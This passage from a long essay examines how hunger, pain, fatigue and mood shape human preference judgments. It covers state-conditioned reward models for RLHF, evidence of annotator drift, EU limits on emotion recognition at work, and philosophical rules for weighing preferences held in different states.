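The obvious remedy is to add the patient's state to the model's input. If s is 1 when she is in pain and 0 otherwise, the formula r(strong) − r(mild) = −1 + 7s fits both states exactly. The model then ranks the mild drug first when she is calm and the strong drug first when she is in pain. These rankings would predict her choices correctly 78% of the time, compared with 59% for the pooled ranking.

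Real reward models have far more to learn, because a state may change the importance of every feature of an answer. In *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Lee, Sun and Liu (2024) calculate scores from facts about the judge, features of the answer, and a table of weights that links each fact to each feature. They use facts like age and education, but hunger or hours since sleep could be used instead. For a reward model with 4,096 features, which they mention, ten measures of state would require 40,960 weights.

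Lee and colleagues reduce this number by assuming that the judge's situation affects preferences through only a few underlying dimensions. With two dimensions, the model needs only 8,212 numbers and correspondingly less data. The assumption seems plausible for hunger, which may mainly change how much taste matters. It's less clear that two dimensions would cover hunger, fear and pain together.

If nobody recorded the state, a developer can fit a mixture. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, train several reward functions r_k together with a gate, a small network that reads the prompt and assigns each function a weight g_k:

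P(y over y′) = Σ g_k(x) σ(r_k(x, y) − r_k(x, y′)).

They then retrain the gate on a few examples that come with written context, such as a note that the user cares about clarity. With 50 such examples per attribute, accuracy was 82% on one test set, compared with 66% for a single reward function. On another, the improvement was smaller, from 76% to 78%.

If the patient types the same question when calm and when in pain, a gate whose only input is the prompt must give the same weights both times. Her choices provide some evidence of her state. If the chance that she is in pain starts at 20%, seeing her pick the strong drug once raises it to 48%. Shen and colleagues retrain their gate on a similar principle, shifting weight toward the functions that best predicted the observed choices. But their contexts were explicit criteria, and they leave implicit contexts to future work. The fitted functions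 also need not correspond to bodily states, just as the intention labelled "tired" in the mouse experiments may have been satiation.

### Few labels and wrong labels

Dividing the labels by state leaves fewer for each. If the patient gives 100 labels, 20 of them in pain, there is a 95% chance that she chooses the strong drug all 20 times. Those answers would be good evidence that she prefers the strong drug in pain, but not of how strongly she prefers it. If her preference were 4 units instead of 6, the two drugs would have equal average utility for her, and there would still be a 70% chance of the same 20 answers. At 6 units, she picks the mild drug in pain only about once in 400 choices. Measuring the strength of her preference could therefore take hundreds of labels given in pain, when she least wants to answer questions.

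*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) faces a similar shortage with a mixture model of how people think humanitarian aid should be shared out. The model's gate takes recorded facts about each participant as input. Nowak cites rules of thumb that call for around 200 respondents per subgroup and at least 50 observations per weight in a neural network. One part of the model has 2,353 weights, so the second rule calls for about 118,000 observations, but Nowak expects only several thousand comparisons per subgroup. The model recovered most of the structure planted in 5.6 million simulated sessions, but Nowak has not yet trained it on real answers.

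*PEBS* (2026) describes partial pooling as the classical remedy for differences between raters. Partial pooling moves each rater's estimate toward the group average, and moves it further when that rater has given few labels. A designer could do the same with states, but this would move the estimate of the patient's preferences in pain toward her preferences when calm, which are a poor guess for a state that reverses them.

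Mistakes in the recorded state can do even more damage. Suppose 10% of the patient's calm labels are marked "pain" and 10% of her pain labels are marked "calm". Because she is usually calm, about 31% of the labels marked "pain" would really come from calm moments. Her learned preference for the strong drug in pain would fall from 6 units to 1.2. Averaging over the recorded states would give −0.35, almost the same as ignoring the state. The model would still rank the drugs correctly within each state.

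Such mistakes are likely if people report their own state. Shabat-Simon, Shuster and colleagues (2018), in *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger*, tested 46 people twice after twelve-hour fasts, once with breakfast before the test and once without. They asked participants how hungry they were and measured a saliva enzyme that increases after eating. The enzyme helped explain how hunger affected people's gambles and reactions to unfair offers, but the self-reports did not. The enzyme is an indirect measure and varies with the time of day. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that an answer to "How hungry are you?" gives the correct value of s.

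### Choosing the state for a new user

After training, the designer must choose a value of s for each user. If the aim is to satisfy the person when the consequences arrive, s should be the target state. A patient who asks in the morning what to take after an afternoon operation should get the ranking for someone in pain, even if she is calm when she asks. Using her current state would build projection bias into the system, with an α of 1.

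The ranking for pain has to come from people who are in pain, or from calm people's predictions corrected for projection bias.

If the target state is uncertain, the designer can average the scores across states, weighted by each state's probability. The patient's system would then recommend the strong drug whenever the chance of pain exceeded 14%. If the uncertainty is about a user's current state, asking the user may be simpler. But an option can also change the state. If the strong drug works, the patient becomes calm but drowsy, and her calm scores favor the mild drug. The designer has to decide whether to judge the drug by her preferences before or after it takes effect.

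The mix of states may also differ between training and use. Lee and colleagues discuss a model that is trained on college students and then used for preschool children. Training on comfortable volunteers and deploying in an emergency department would be a similar mistake. As a safeguard, they choose the option with the best pessimistic estimate, which penalises options whose scores are uncertain. In a rarely sampled state, this could backfire by penalising strong pain relief because few people in pain had rated it.

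### Whether a unit means the same in every state

All these averages assume that one unit of utility means the same when the patient is calm as when she is in pain. In the Bradley-Terry model, one unit is the difference in utility at which a person picks the better option 73% of the time, so its size depends on how random her choices are. If pain makes her choose more consistently, the estimated difference between two options will be larger even if the difference matters no more to her.

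Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, express this with a noise scale q. In their work it depends on the prompt, but it could equally depend on the state:

P(y over y′ | s) = σ((r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s)) / q(s)).

From the patient's choices, we can infer only the ratio of the utility difference to q. Her 6 units in pain could be a difference of 6 with q = 1, or a difference of 3 with q = 0.5. In the second case, if q = 1 when she is calm, her average utility difference is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2, which favours the mild drug, as the pooled model did. So whether pooling gets her average wrong depends on an assumption about noise that her choices can't confirm.

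The objection doesn't justify pooling, because the pooled ranking also depends on noise. If the noise in all the patient's choices tripled, she would choose the strong drug in 51% of the pooled comparisons and the model would rank it first, even though her preferences hadn't changed. Shirali and colleagues give a similar example in which doubling the noise reverses the ranking. The rankings within each state are unaffected, because dividing by a positive number can't change which option is better. A designer who knows the target state can use its ranking without comparing units between states.

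Experiments suggest that states change how noisy choices are, but not always in the same direction. *Human risk taking and metabolic state* reports that a night without sleep made people's choices more random without changing their risk taking, and *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* describes similar effects of sleep loss in several other studies. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, marmosets chose more consistently when hungry, but their food preferences apparently didn't change. Shabat-Simon and colleagues found no detectable effect of hunger on consistency in people.

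Hunger can also change preferences themselves. In *Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice*, March and Gluth (2025) had 70 people choose between tastier and healthier foods, once hungry and once after a protein shake. By modelling response times and eye movements as well as choices, they estimated the weight of taste relative to health separately from how cautiously people decided. Hunger raised this relative weight. A change in noise alone wouldn't do this, because it scales all differences by the same factor.

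A model that allows only the noise to vary can therefore represent a change in preferences as irrationality. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) assumes one reward function for everyone and multiplies differences in reward by a scale that represents the judge's rationality and depends on their context. To fit the patient's judgments, this scale would have to be positive in one state and negative in the other, and the paper interprets a negative scale as non-expert or even adversarial judgment. Researchers have to fix part of the scale in advance, because they can't otherwise separate it from the reward using the data. If they set it to 1 for calm people, the model will represent patients in pain as reliably wrong about pain relief, and if they set it to 1 for people in pain, it will represent calm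 patients as wrong instead.

To put the units on a common scale, a designer needs something worth the same in both states. Khorasani and colleagues prove that known margins (known amounts by which one option must beat another) can sometimes determine the noise. Money might serve as a margin. Suppose €10 is always worth 2 units to the patient. While she is in pain, the designer asks her to choose between the drugs again, with €10 added to the price of the strong one. She would still choose the strong drug 98% of the time if q = 1, but only 88% of the time if q = 0.5. She has to choose both with and without the surcharge, because if it were always there, the designer couldn't tell its effect from the drug being less attractive. Ordinary labels such as "much better" don't supply margins of known size.

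However, a person may value money differently in different states. Someone in severe pain may barely notice a €10 surcharge, so her willingness to pay it would overstate how much she wants the drug. The evidence on whether visceral states affect choices about unrelated goods is mixed, so money may not be a reliable measure for comparing preferences across states.

Even with a common unit, comparisons within a state can't show how well off the patient is in one state compared with another. Adding 10 to all her scores in the calm state wouldn't change any prediction. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a rule for combining each option's scores therefore gives a consistent ranking only if it is a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added. Choosing the option whose worst score across states is highest fails this test, because adding a constant to one state's scores could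 change which option is chosen. A weighted sum avoids this problem, but her choices between drugs can't determine how much weight each state should get.

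## Evidence from the people who label data for language models

Companies pay annotators to compare or rate chatbot answers. There is little direct evidence that annotators' bodily or emotional states change the labels developers use for training, but annotators presumably get tired, bored and upset at work. They also usually judge on behalf of users who are in a different state, and Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch found that when people guess the preferences of someone in a different state, their guesses lean toward their own state.

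### The rater state hypothesis

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strain at work may change which answers annotators prefer. They define a rater state shift as a systematic, sustained change in an annotator's state during the work, shaped by working conditions and wider pressures. The shift becomes a rater state confound when the recorded label reflects that state instead of a stable judgment about the answers. A shift doesn't always produce a confound, since a miserable annotator may still pick the clearer of two explanations of photosynthesis.

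Suppose a share f of the labels comes from annotators in a bodily or emotional state that raises their probability of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ. When all the labels are pooled, the probability of that choice rises by f·δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, a probability of 50% becomes 53%. Collecting more labels from the same workforce would not remove this three-point increase.

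The reward model's score difference for that pair rises by ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12. Later training can amplify the effect of this increase, which in the idealised case from the previous section multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12β), or about 1.1 when β is 1 and 3.3 when β is 10. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured f or δ in a real labelling project.

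Annotators who work for the same vendor may share schedules, rules and distressing material, so their labels carry less information than the same number of independent labels. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and provide only about as much information as 48 independent annotators. The three-point shift stays the same size but becomes much harder to detect, because the standard error with 48 independent labels is about seven points. The usual checks may also miss the shift, because annotators who share a state can agree with one another, and a reward model trained on their labels will do well on a test set labeled by the same people.

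Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained annotators to favour answers that acknowledge the user's feelings at once, validate them unconditionally, mirror them, and put off practical advice. They make five predictions:

1. Annotators' preference for unconditional validation grows with their cumulative exposure to distressing content.
2. Models trained on such labels show this style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and least on factual questions.
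3. Models whose annotators worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts and least on neutral ones.
4. When a user is distressed, affected models do much more validating than redirecting toward help or ways of coping.
5. When a prompt falls between a safety refusal and emotional support, such as an expression of suicidal thoughts, affected models tend to offer support instead of a stock refusal.

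Only the first prediction is about annotators, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The others are about finished models, which might be warm because their developers wanted them to be. The proposed pilot study would compare three training stages of an open model, Tülu 3 8B, on 200 prompts. GPT-4o rated the new comparisons for the preference stage, so a positive result would show that the measures can detect the style, but not that any human annotator's state caused it.

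The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have faced violent and abusive material, high quotas and little support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited, and don't claim that a state shift entered any particular model's training data. Strain might carry over when workers move between safety labelling and preference ranking, in which case labels should vary with a worker's earlier assignments. It might also arise during ranking itself, when prompts describe abuse or self-harm, and labels should then drift within a session as distressing prompts accumulate. Stable labels, after allowing for topic, model version and changes in the instructions, would count against the hypothesis.

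### The same person rating the same answer twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for annotators who contradicted themselves in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which one person rated the same answer to the same prompt from the same model on different occasions and gave scores at least 15 points apart. The gaps averaged 35 points and went as high as 90. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

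The researchers then classified the cases by hand:

| Classification | Cases | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude (no real opinion) | 25 | 36.5 points |
| Constructed preference (an opinion formed on the spot) | 14 | 33.1 points |
| Measurement artifact (for example, careless reading) | 4 | 31.0 points |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 points |

These cases can't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The researchers also report that 136 of 683 pairs of similar items, or 20%, differed by at least 15 points. This is hard to reconcile with the average gap they report for all the pairs, which is 23.7 points. If the other 547 pairs differed by less than 15 points, the 136 would need an average gap of at least 58 points.

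The classification also depends heavily on the coders' view of what people can have preferences about. They could think of no plausible preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. The scheme has no category for a change of state. If an annotator scores a cheerful greeting high in the morning and low at midnight, they may have enjoyed it the first time and found it a waste of time the second, with a real opinion on both occasions, or they may have entered the scores carelessly. Their other scores from the same sittings could help show which, because a bad mood should lower many scores together, while carelessness should scatter them. However, a mood that lowered every score equally would not change which answer scores higher in a comparison.

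Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, measured drift within annotators more directly, although not on preference data. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate. In each of two batches, they labelled 40 early items a second time, without being told which ones. One gave the same label 76% of the time and the other 84%.

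The first of these annotators reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase, and found 11.5% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the main set and 17.9% in a set labelled later. Growing irritation with the task could explain the increase, but the rate for 2026 papers had not changed between the first two batches, and the later set contained different papers. Still, the hidden repeats added only about 8% to the work, and the random order spread any drift across the groups of papers the researchers wanted to compare.

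### Falling agreement over ten weeks

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) studied three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a short training round, the students worked through seven batches between March and May. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, measured with a version of kappa that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected if everyone chose labels at random. With five labels, this means that two students agreed on average on about 94% of the tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last.

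The students also gave the same label several times in a row more often. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, most clearly for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot. But the released dataset is 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, and labels in those proportions, in random order, would produce an average run of about 1.6. The runs could therefore have grown because later batches contained more tweets of one kind.

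Speed did not predict agreement. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off. The best predictor was how far apart in time they had labelled the same tweet:

| Time between first and last student's label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1–60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
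| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who worked at the same time had similar energy levels and a similar sense of the borderline cases. Energy levels seem unlikely to explain the first drop in agreement, since they don't usually change much within an hour, and agreement was no lower after several hours than after several minutes. The labelling tool didn't show students each other's answers, but students who labelled the same item within a minute of each other may have been sitting together and talking. Later batches also had much longer gaps between students, so it's hard to separate the effect of the gap from other changes during the project.

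The academic calendar is another possible explanation. The fifth batch coincided with deadlines and tests, and the seventh ran into the end of the semester. Exam stress may have affected the labels, but nobody recorded how the students felt, and they may just have been busy or forgotten the guidelines.

Neither study isolates the effect of a visceral state. The PRISM analysis has repeated judgments by the same person but no record of hunger, fatigue or mood. The Setswana study has precise times but measures agreement between people, which can stay high even if fatigue shifts everyone's judgment in the same direction.

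### Assigning work by mood and fatigue

Some researchers want to use annotators' states before establishing how much those states matter. Mortágua (2025) proposes a system that chooses who should label each item by ranking the available annotators on past accuracy, current mood and fatigue (*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, master's thesis, University of Coimbra).

Mortágua tested the system on three groups of 30 simulated annotators. She set each point of mood on a ten-point scale to change an annotator's accuracy by 6%. She based this figure on studies of productivity in tasks such as adding numbers and selling by telephone, and reduced their estimates to be cautious. Fatigue began after 50 labels and rose one level with every 20 more. She found no measurements of how much each level should lower accuracy, so she tried both 2% and 4%.

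The full system obtained 37% more correct labels than one that used only past accuracy when the fatigue penalty was 2%, and 42% more when it was 4%. The accuracy of the models trained on those labels improved much less, by about 2.5% and 3.7%. Some gain was almost guaranteed, because the system was given each simulated annotator's mood and used the same penalties as the simulation. The simpler system could also keep sending work to one accurate person until they were exhausted. An annotator who did all 204 labels in a work period would lose 16 or 32 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the penalty. Sharing the work evenly might have achieved much of the improvement without information about mood.

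### Discarding judgments or keeping them

All five of Mortágua's test datasets had right answers, such as the identity of a handwritten digit. A tired annotator who reads a 7 as a 1 has made a mistake, and it makes sense to ask someone else, but one who prefers the shorter of two chatbot answers may be accurately reporting what tired people want.

Suppose annotators choose the shorter answer 30% of the time in the morning and 70% of the time late at night. A developer who discards the night labels will train a chatbot that gives tired users longer answers than they want. A developer who keeps them and records each annotator's state can train a reward model that takes state into account, and so serve both rested and tired users. Before deciding, the developer should repeat some of the comparisons on another night. If people choose similarly when they are equally tired, the night labels reflect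 a preference specific to that state, but if their choices change from night to night, the labels are probably mostly noise.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, and improving the questions that produce constructed preferences. Some labels should clearly be excluded, such as the 91 points one PRISM annotator gave to an answer that merely repeated the user's message. But without a record of the annotator's state, a developer may mistake a preference that changes with that state for a lack of preference.

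Discarding labels can also change the results. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistent annotators tend to be more permissive. The limits of the scale may explain part of the difference, since someone who rates everything between 90 and 100 can't be inconsistent by 15 points. It is not yet known whether such filtering produces better reward models.

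Distress is a harder case than tiredness. A calm annotator who judges what would comfort a grieving user is predicting the preferences of someone in a more emotional state, while an upset annotator is at least closer to that state. However, distress from hours of violent images may not resemble grief, and a user may later regret getting only the comfort they wanted at the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk similarly warn that strained annotators may reward validation that clinicians, or people on reflection, would not recommend.

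### What a dataset would need to record

Preference datasets usually contain the prompt, the answers and the label, often with a time and sometimes with an identifier for the annotator. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list what is usually missing, including time on task, breaks, workload and the content the annotator saw earlier. A dataset for studying states would need at least the following:

| Information | How to collect it | What it would help to test |
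|---|---|---|
| Time on task and breaks | Log the start, end and time of each judgment | Whether choices drift during a session and recover after rest |
| Recent exposure | Keep the order of items and a history of earlier assignments | Whether distressing material changes later choices |
| Self-reported state | Ask briefly about hunger, tiredness, pain and mood during the session | Whether choices vary with the state itself |
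| Repeated judgments | Show some comparisons again in the same state and in another one | Whether a change reflects the state or ordinary inconsistency |

Times alone are a poor substitute for the third row, because a two-hour gap may mean that the annotator had lunch, took a nap or did another job. Self-reports also have problems, as the earlier study of hunger and saliva showed, but they at least distinguish annotators who say they are exhausted from those who say they are bored.

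Better records still wouldn't show whether tiredness changes people's choices, because annotators may see different prompts at the end of a shift than at the start. A developer could fix this by randomly choosing who judges a given comparison when fresh and who judges it when tired. If tiredness moved choices from 50% to 65%, as in the illustration above, about 170 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a move to 53% would take about 4,300 in each group. A study could therefore detect a large effect of a common state with fairly few people, but a small effect could go unnoticed in most research projects and still affect a large training set.

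### What European law allows

A company might prefer to detect annotators' states automatically instead of interrupting them with questions, but the European Union's AI Act limits this. Its ban on AI systems that infer emotions at work has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety purposes, but collecting better training data is unlikely to qualify as either.

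The ban covers only systems that use biometric data, which according to the law firm Freshfields includes facial expressions, posture and typing patterns. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines exclude fatigue and pain, which they class as physical states. According to CMS, another law firm, the Act prohibits a call centre from tracking its employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition. Likewise, a labelling company could not use a webcam to detect frustration. Under the Commission's guidelines, it could apparently use typing patterns to detect tiredness if the system did not also infer irritation from them.

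Self-reported mood appears to fall outside this ban, because the system infers nothing from the person's body. Lewis Silkin (2025) notes that inferring emotion from written text is also outside it, so software that analysed annotators' written comments might be allowed too.

A separate law on platform work may be stricter, because its wording is not limited to biometric data. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) forbids digital labour platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process "any personal data on the emotional or psychological state" of a worker. A platform that fed workers' own mood ratings into a system like Mortágua's would probably break this rule. It's less clear whether the rule covers a voluntary questionnaire that researchers analyse separately, or questions about hunger and fatigue.

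Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so there is little evidence of how it works in practice. According to Mondaq, it protects people who do platform work in the EU, wherever the platform is established. It may not cover annotators whom a company employs directly.

Self-reports also depend on trust. If annotators lose their next paid task when they admit to being exhausted, many will say they feel fine. A company that wants honest answers would have to hide those answers from whoever assigns the work, so it couldn't use them to choose annotators by mood.

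## Rules for weighing judgments from different states

A company that accurately recorded everyone's state would know what people want when hungry and what they want when full, but it would still have to decide what to do when those judgments conflict. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed several rules for this, and the rules can give opposite answers from the same data.

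### When there is nothing to weigh

A vending machine can sell crisps to people who are hungry and fruit to people who aren't. People eat the snack in the same state they bought it in, so nobody has to decide which state matters more. The machine can follow the judgment a person makes in each state, unless the person has asked for a choice made in one state to bind them in the other, as the hotel guest who refused a television did.

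A designer has to weigh judgments from different states when one decision affects several of those states, as the choice of a mattress does. Irreversible decisions raise the same problem. An angry employee who tells a software assistant to send a resignation letter may be unemployed for months, even if the anger passes within an hour. If the assistant can hold the letter until morning, the employee can judge it again when probably calmer, but some decisions can't wait that long.

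### One snack for ten occasions

Suppose an office has room for only one kind of snack. An employee will eat it four times when hungry and six times when full, and the manager knows what each snack is worth to her in each state.

| Stock | Value when hungry (4 occasions) | Value when satiated (6 occasions) | Average over ten occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisps | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Fruit | 4 | 5 | 4.6 |
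| Both, if there were room | 9 | 5 | 6.6 |

Five simple rules give these results for the single snack:

| Rule | Crisps | Fruit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight each state by how often it occurs | 4.8 | 4.6 | Crisps |
| Rescale each state to run from 0 to 1, then weight by frequency | 0.4 | 0.6 | Fruit |
| Protect the worse-off state (compare the lowest scores) | 2 | 4 | Fruit |
| Follow the satiated state alone | 2 | 5 | Fruit |
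| Require both states to agree | – | – | No ranking |

The frequency rule narrowly favours crisps. They win only if the employee is hungry on more than 37.5% of occasions, so fruit would win by 4.7 to 4.1 if there were three hungry occasions instead of four.

Stocking both snacks is worth 1.8 units more per occasion than stocking crisps alone, so the manager should stock both unless the wasted food and lost shelf space come to more than that. The full gain depends on the employee getting the right snack each time, but a machine that handed out snacks by guessing her state would still beat crisps alone if it guessed correctly more than about 53% of the time.

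### Averaging over a person's selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends a version of averaging. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person whose values change as a group of selves, and asks how the present self should decide on behalf of all of them. Most of his examples involve slow changes. One man is considering a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to charity, although he knows that once he retires he will want his children to have the money. Pettigrew's rule gives each option a weighted average of the utilities that the different selves attach to it. Applied to bodily states, it becomes

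U(y) = Σ w(s) u(y, s),

where u(y, s) is the utility of option y in state s and the weights w(s) add up to 1.

He averages utilities but not beliefs. Someone deciding for a group can use her own best estimate of the facts, because everyone in the group wants that estimate to be accurate. But the other members would have reason to object if she considered only her own tastes.

Treating each of the employee's ten snack breaks as a separate self with equal weight gives the frequency rule. Its main attraction is that every occasion counts the same, however the designer labels the states. If each state gets equal weight instead, the result can depend on the labels. With two states, crisps would win by 5.5 to 4.5. But if the designer split "satiated" into "just eaten" and "comfortable", with the same scores in both, fruit would win by 4.7 to 4.3.

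Pettigrew also argues for weighted averages in general. He thinks a compromise between selves should be no further from any of them than necessary. If distance between sets of scores is measured like distance on a map, then any compromise that isn't a weighted average can be replaced by one that is closer to every self. Protecting the worse-off state fails this test. It gives crisps a score of 2 and fruit 4, but scores of 2.1 and 5.0 would be closer both to the hungry self's 9 and 4 and to the satiated self's 2 and 5.

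Someone who wants to protect the worse-off state could reply that their aim was to keep any state from going very badly, not to stay close to anyone's scores. That seems reasonable if one of the states is agony, but it's less appealing for snacks. The rule would still pick fruit if the employee were hungry on nine of the ten occasions, when crisps would average 8.3 and fruit 4.1. The rule also has the flaw noted earlier, that adding a constant to one state's scores can change which snack it picks. Here, adding 3 to both satiated scores would switch it to crisps.

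Pettigrew's argument leaves the weights open, and in the snack example the weights determine the answer. He finds few rational limits on them, but suggests that people may want to give more weight to selves with whom they are closely connected, for example through shared memories, beliefs and values. This could matter a lot for a decision about retirement, but a person's memories, beliefs and values are nearly the same before and after lunch, so connectedness gives little reason to depart from equal weights.

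### Putting the states on one scale

A weighted average of judgments from different states needs a common unit of utility, which choices alone can't supply. For example, a patient's choice of pain relief shows what they prefer while in pain, but not how strong that preference is compared with one they have in another state. Rescaling each state's scores to run from 0 to 1 is one way to try to get around this, because it prevents a state with inflated scores from dominating the average.

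But the rescaled scores depend on which options are on the list. Suppose the manager adds tinned sardines, which are worth 4 to the employee when she is hungry and −10 when she is satiated. The sardines lower the bottom of the satiated scale, so that crisps score 0.8 on it and fruit scores 1. The weighted averages become 0.88 for crisps and 0.6 for fruit, so the rule now picks crisps instead of fruit, even though nobody would stock the sardines. Pettigrew makes a similar objection with the example of a man who imagines ever worse catastrophes. Each one lowers the bottom of his scale and so raises the rescaled value of a lemon ice cream, although he wants the ice cream no more than before.

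Pettigrew prefers asking people to compare differences. The employee might say that hunger adds as much to the value of crisps as some other improvement would add when she is full. Two suitable comparisons are enough to put both states on one scale, and she doesn't have to report the absolute strength of any desire.

Such comparisons require her to judge one state while in another, and projection bias distorts those judgments. Suppose she has an α of 0.3 and sets the scale while satiated. She would rate crisps when hungry at 6.9 instead of 9, and fruit at 4.3 instead of 4. Fruit would then have the higher average over ten occasions, at 4.7 to 4.0. If she set the scale while hungry, crisps would have the higher average, at 6.1 to 4.4. Pettigrew's method may work better for his own examples, where people can look back over years, but a designer who used it for hunger would need to correct for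 projection first.

### Requiring the states to agree

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel avoid comparing units by working directly with choices. Roughly, they say that a person unambiguously chooses x over y, written xP\*y, if she never chooses y when x is available. They propose this relation as a measure of what makes her better off. If her choices between x and y conflict, the relation doesn't rank them.

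The employee takes crisps when hungry and fruit when satiated, so the relation doesn't rank her options if they are described only as crisps and fruit. Bernheim and Rangel would describe them differently. They distinguish conditions of experience, which stay the same if somebody else makes the decision, from conditions of choice, which don't. A red car, for example, is still red if a planner picks it for you. They treat hunger as part of the option, so that an option specifies what she eats in each state of hunger. This fits the hunger she will feel when she eats, but by the same test, the hunger she feels while choosing for another day looks like a condition of choice.

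On this reading, the relation compares whole plans, such as "crisps on all ten occasions", and asks whether she picks the same plan in both states. If she predicted perfectly and cared equally about every occasion, she would prefer crisps to fruit whenever anyone asked, by 4.8 to 4.6. The relation would then rank crisps above fruit. With an α of 0.3, she would value the plans as follows:

| State when choosing | Crisps every time | Fruit every time | Crisps when hungry, fruit when satiated |
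|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 6.1 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Satiated | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.8 |

She would now choose the mixed plan over either single snack in both states, so the relation supports stocking both if there is room. It can't rank crisps against fruit because the two states rank them differently, and any α above about 0.06 would cause this conflict. Projection bias can therefore create disagreement between states even when a person with perfect foresight would be consistent.

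Bernheim and Rangel prove that the relation never produces a cycle, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. They also show that no other criterion can rank more options without overruling some choice. Ranking crisps against fruit here would therefore mean overruling at least one of the employee's choices.

However, the relation often gives no guidance. One contrary choice in a thousand blocks a ranking, even if the person was panicking when she made it. In the Amsterdam snack experiment, about half of the office workers who were satisfied both times switched between the healthy and unhealthy snacks. If both of their choices count, the relation ranks neither kind of snack as better for them. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that across all conceivable situations, inconsistencies might be so common that choices would be nearly useless as a guide, so they allow an analyst to exclude suspect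 choices before applying the relation.

### Deciding which judgments to exclude

An analyst who is free to exclude choices can get almost any answer. If the manager drops the employee's hungry judgments because they favour crisps, the remaining judgments will all favour fruit, but that agreement will only reflect the manager's own preference for fruit. To justify an exclusion, the manager needs evidence of error that doesn't depend on disliking the result.

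Bernheim and Rangel suggest excluding choices made when the person is confused or manipulated. They are more cautious about excluding either choice when a person changes their mind as consumption approaches. Some people trust the earlier choice because they think choosing in advance makes lapses of self-control less likely, while others trust the later one because they think people properly appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel say the pattern of choices can't settle which view is right, so they would keep both choices and accept the ambiguity.

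Predictions are easier to test, because a researcher can compare them with matched judgments. If they are usually wrong in the same direction, the researcher has grounds for excluding them that don't depend on whether the employee predicted crisps or fruit. The same test can't discredit what she wants while she is hungry, because that judgment has no later fact to match. Excluding both sets of predictions in the snack example leaves the original scores of 9 and 4 when hungry and 2 and 5 when satiated, which still conflict.

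The best reason to follow the satiated state alone is probably that a calm person can consider all ten occasions without a pressing urge. Philosophers who define good judgments as those of an ideal observer often require calm. But Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that one well-known version also requires the observer to be fully informed and vividly imaginative. Someone who has just eaten is calm, but evidence about projection bias suggests that she often fails to imagine hunger vividly. If the manager follows her satiated judgment, she will lose 5 units on every hungry occasion.

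Pettigrew suggests a different way to tell whether a want should count. He discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religion, but who becomes terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill's values haven't changed and that terror is interfering with the link between his values and his actions. He says the same about a visceral urge for chocolate in someone who still cares more about health. Economists often treat temptation as a temporary change in preferences, but Pettigrew points to the feeling of being pulled in two directions, which would be hard to explain if the person's values had switched. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who converts after days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, is fatally injured on the way home, and acts on her new values when she asks for a priest.

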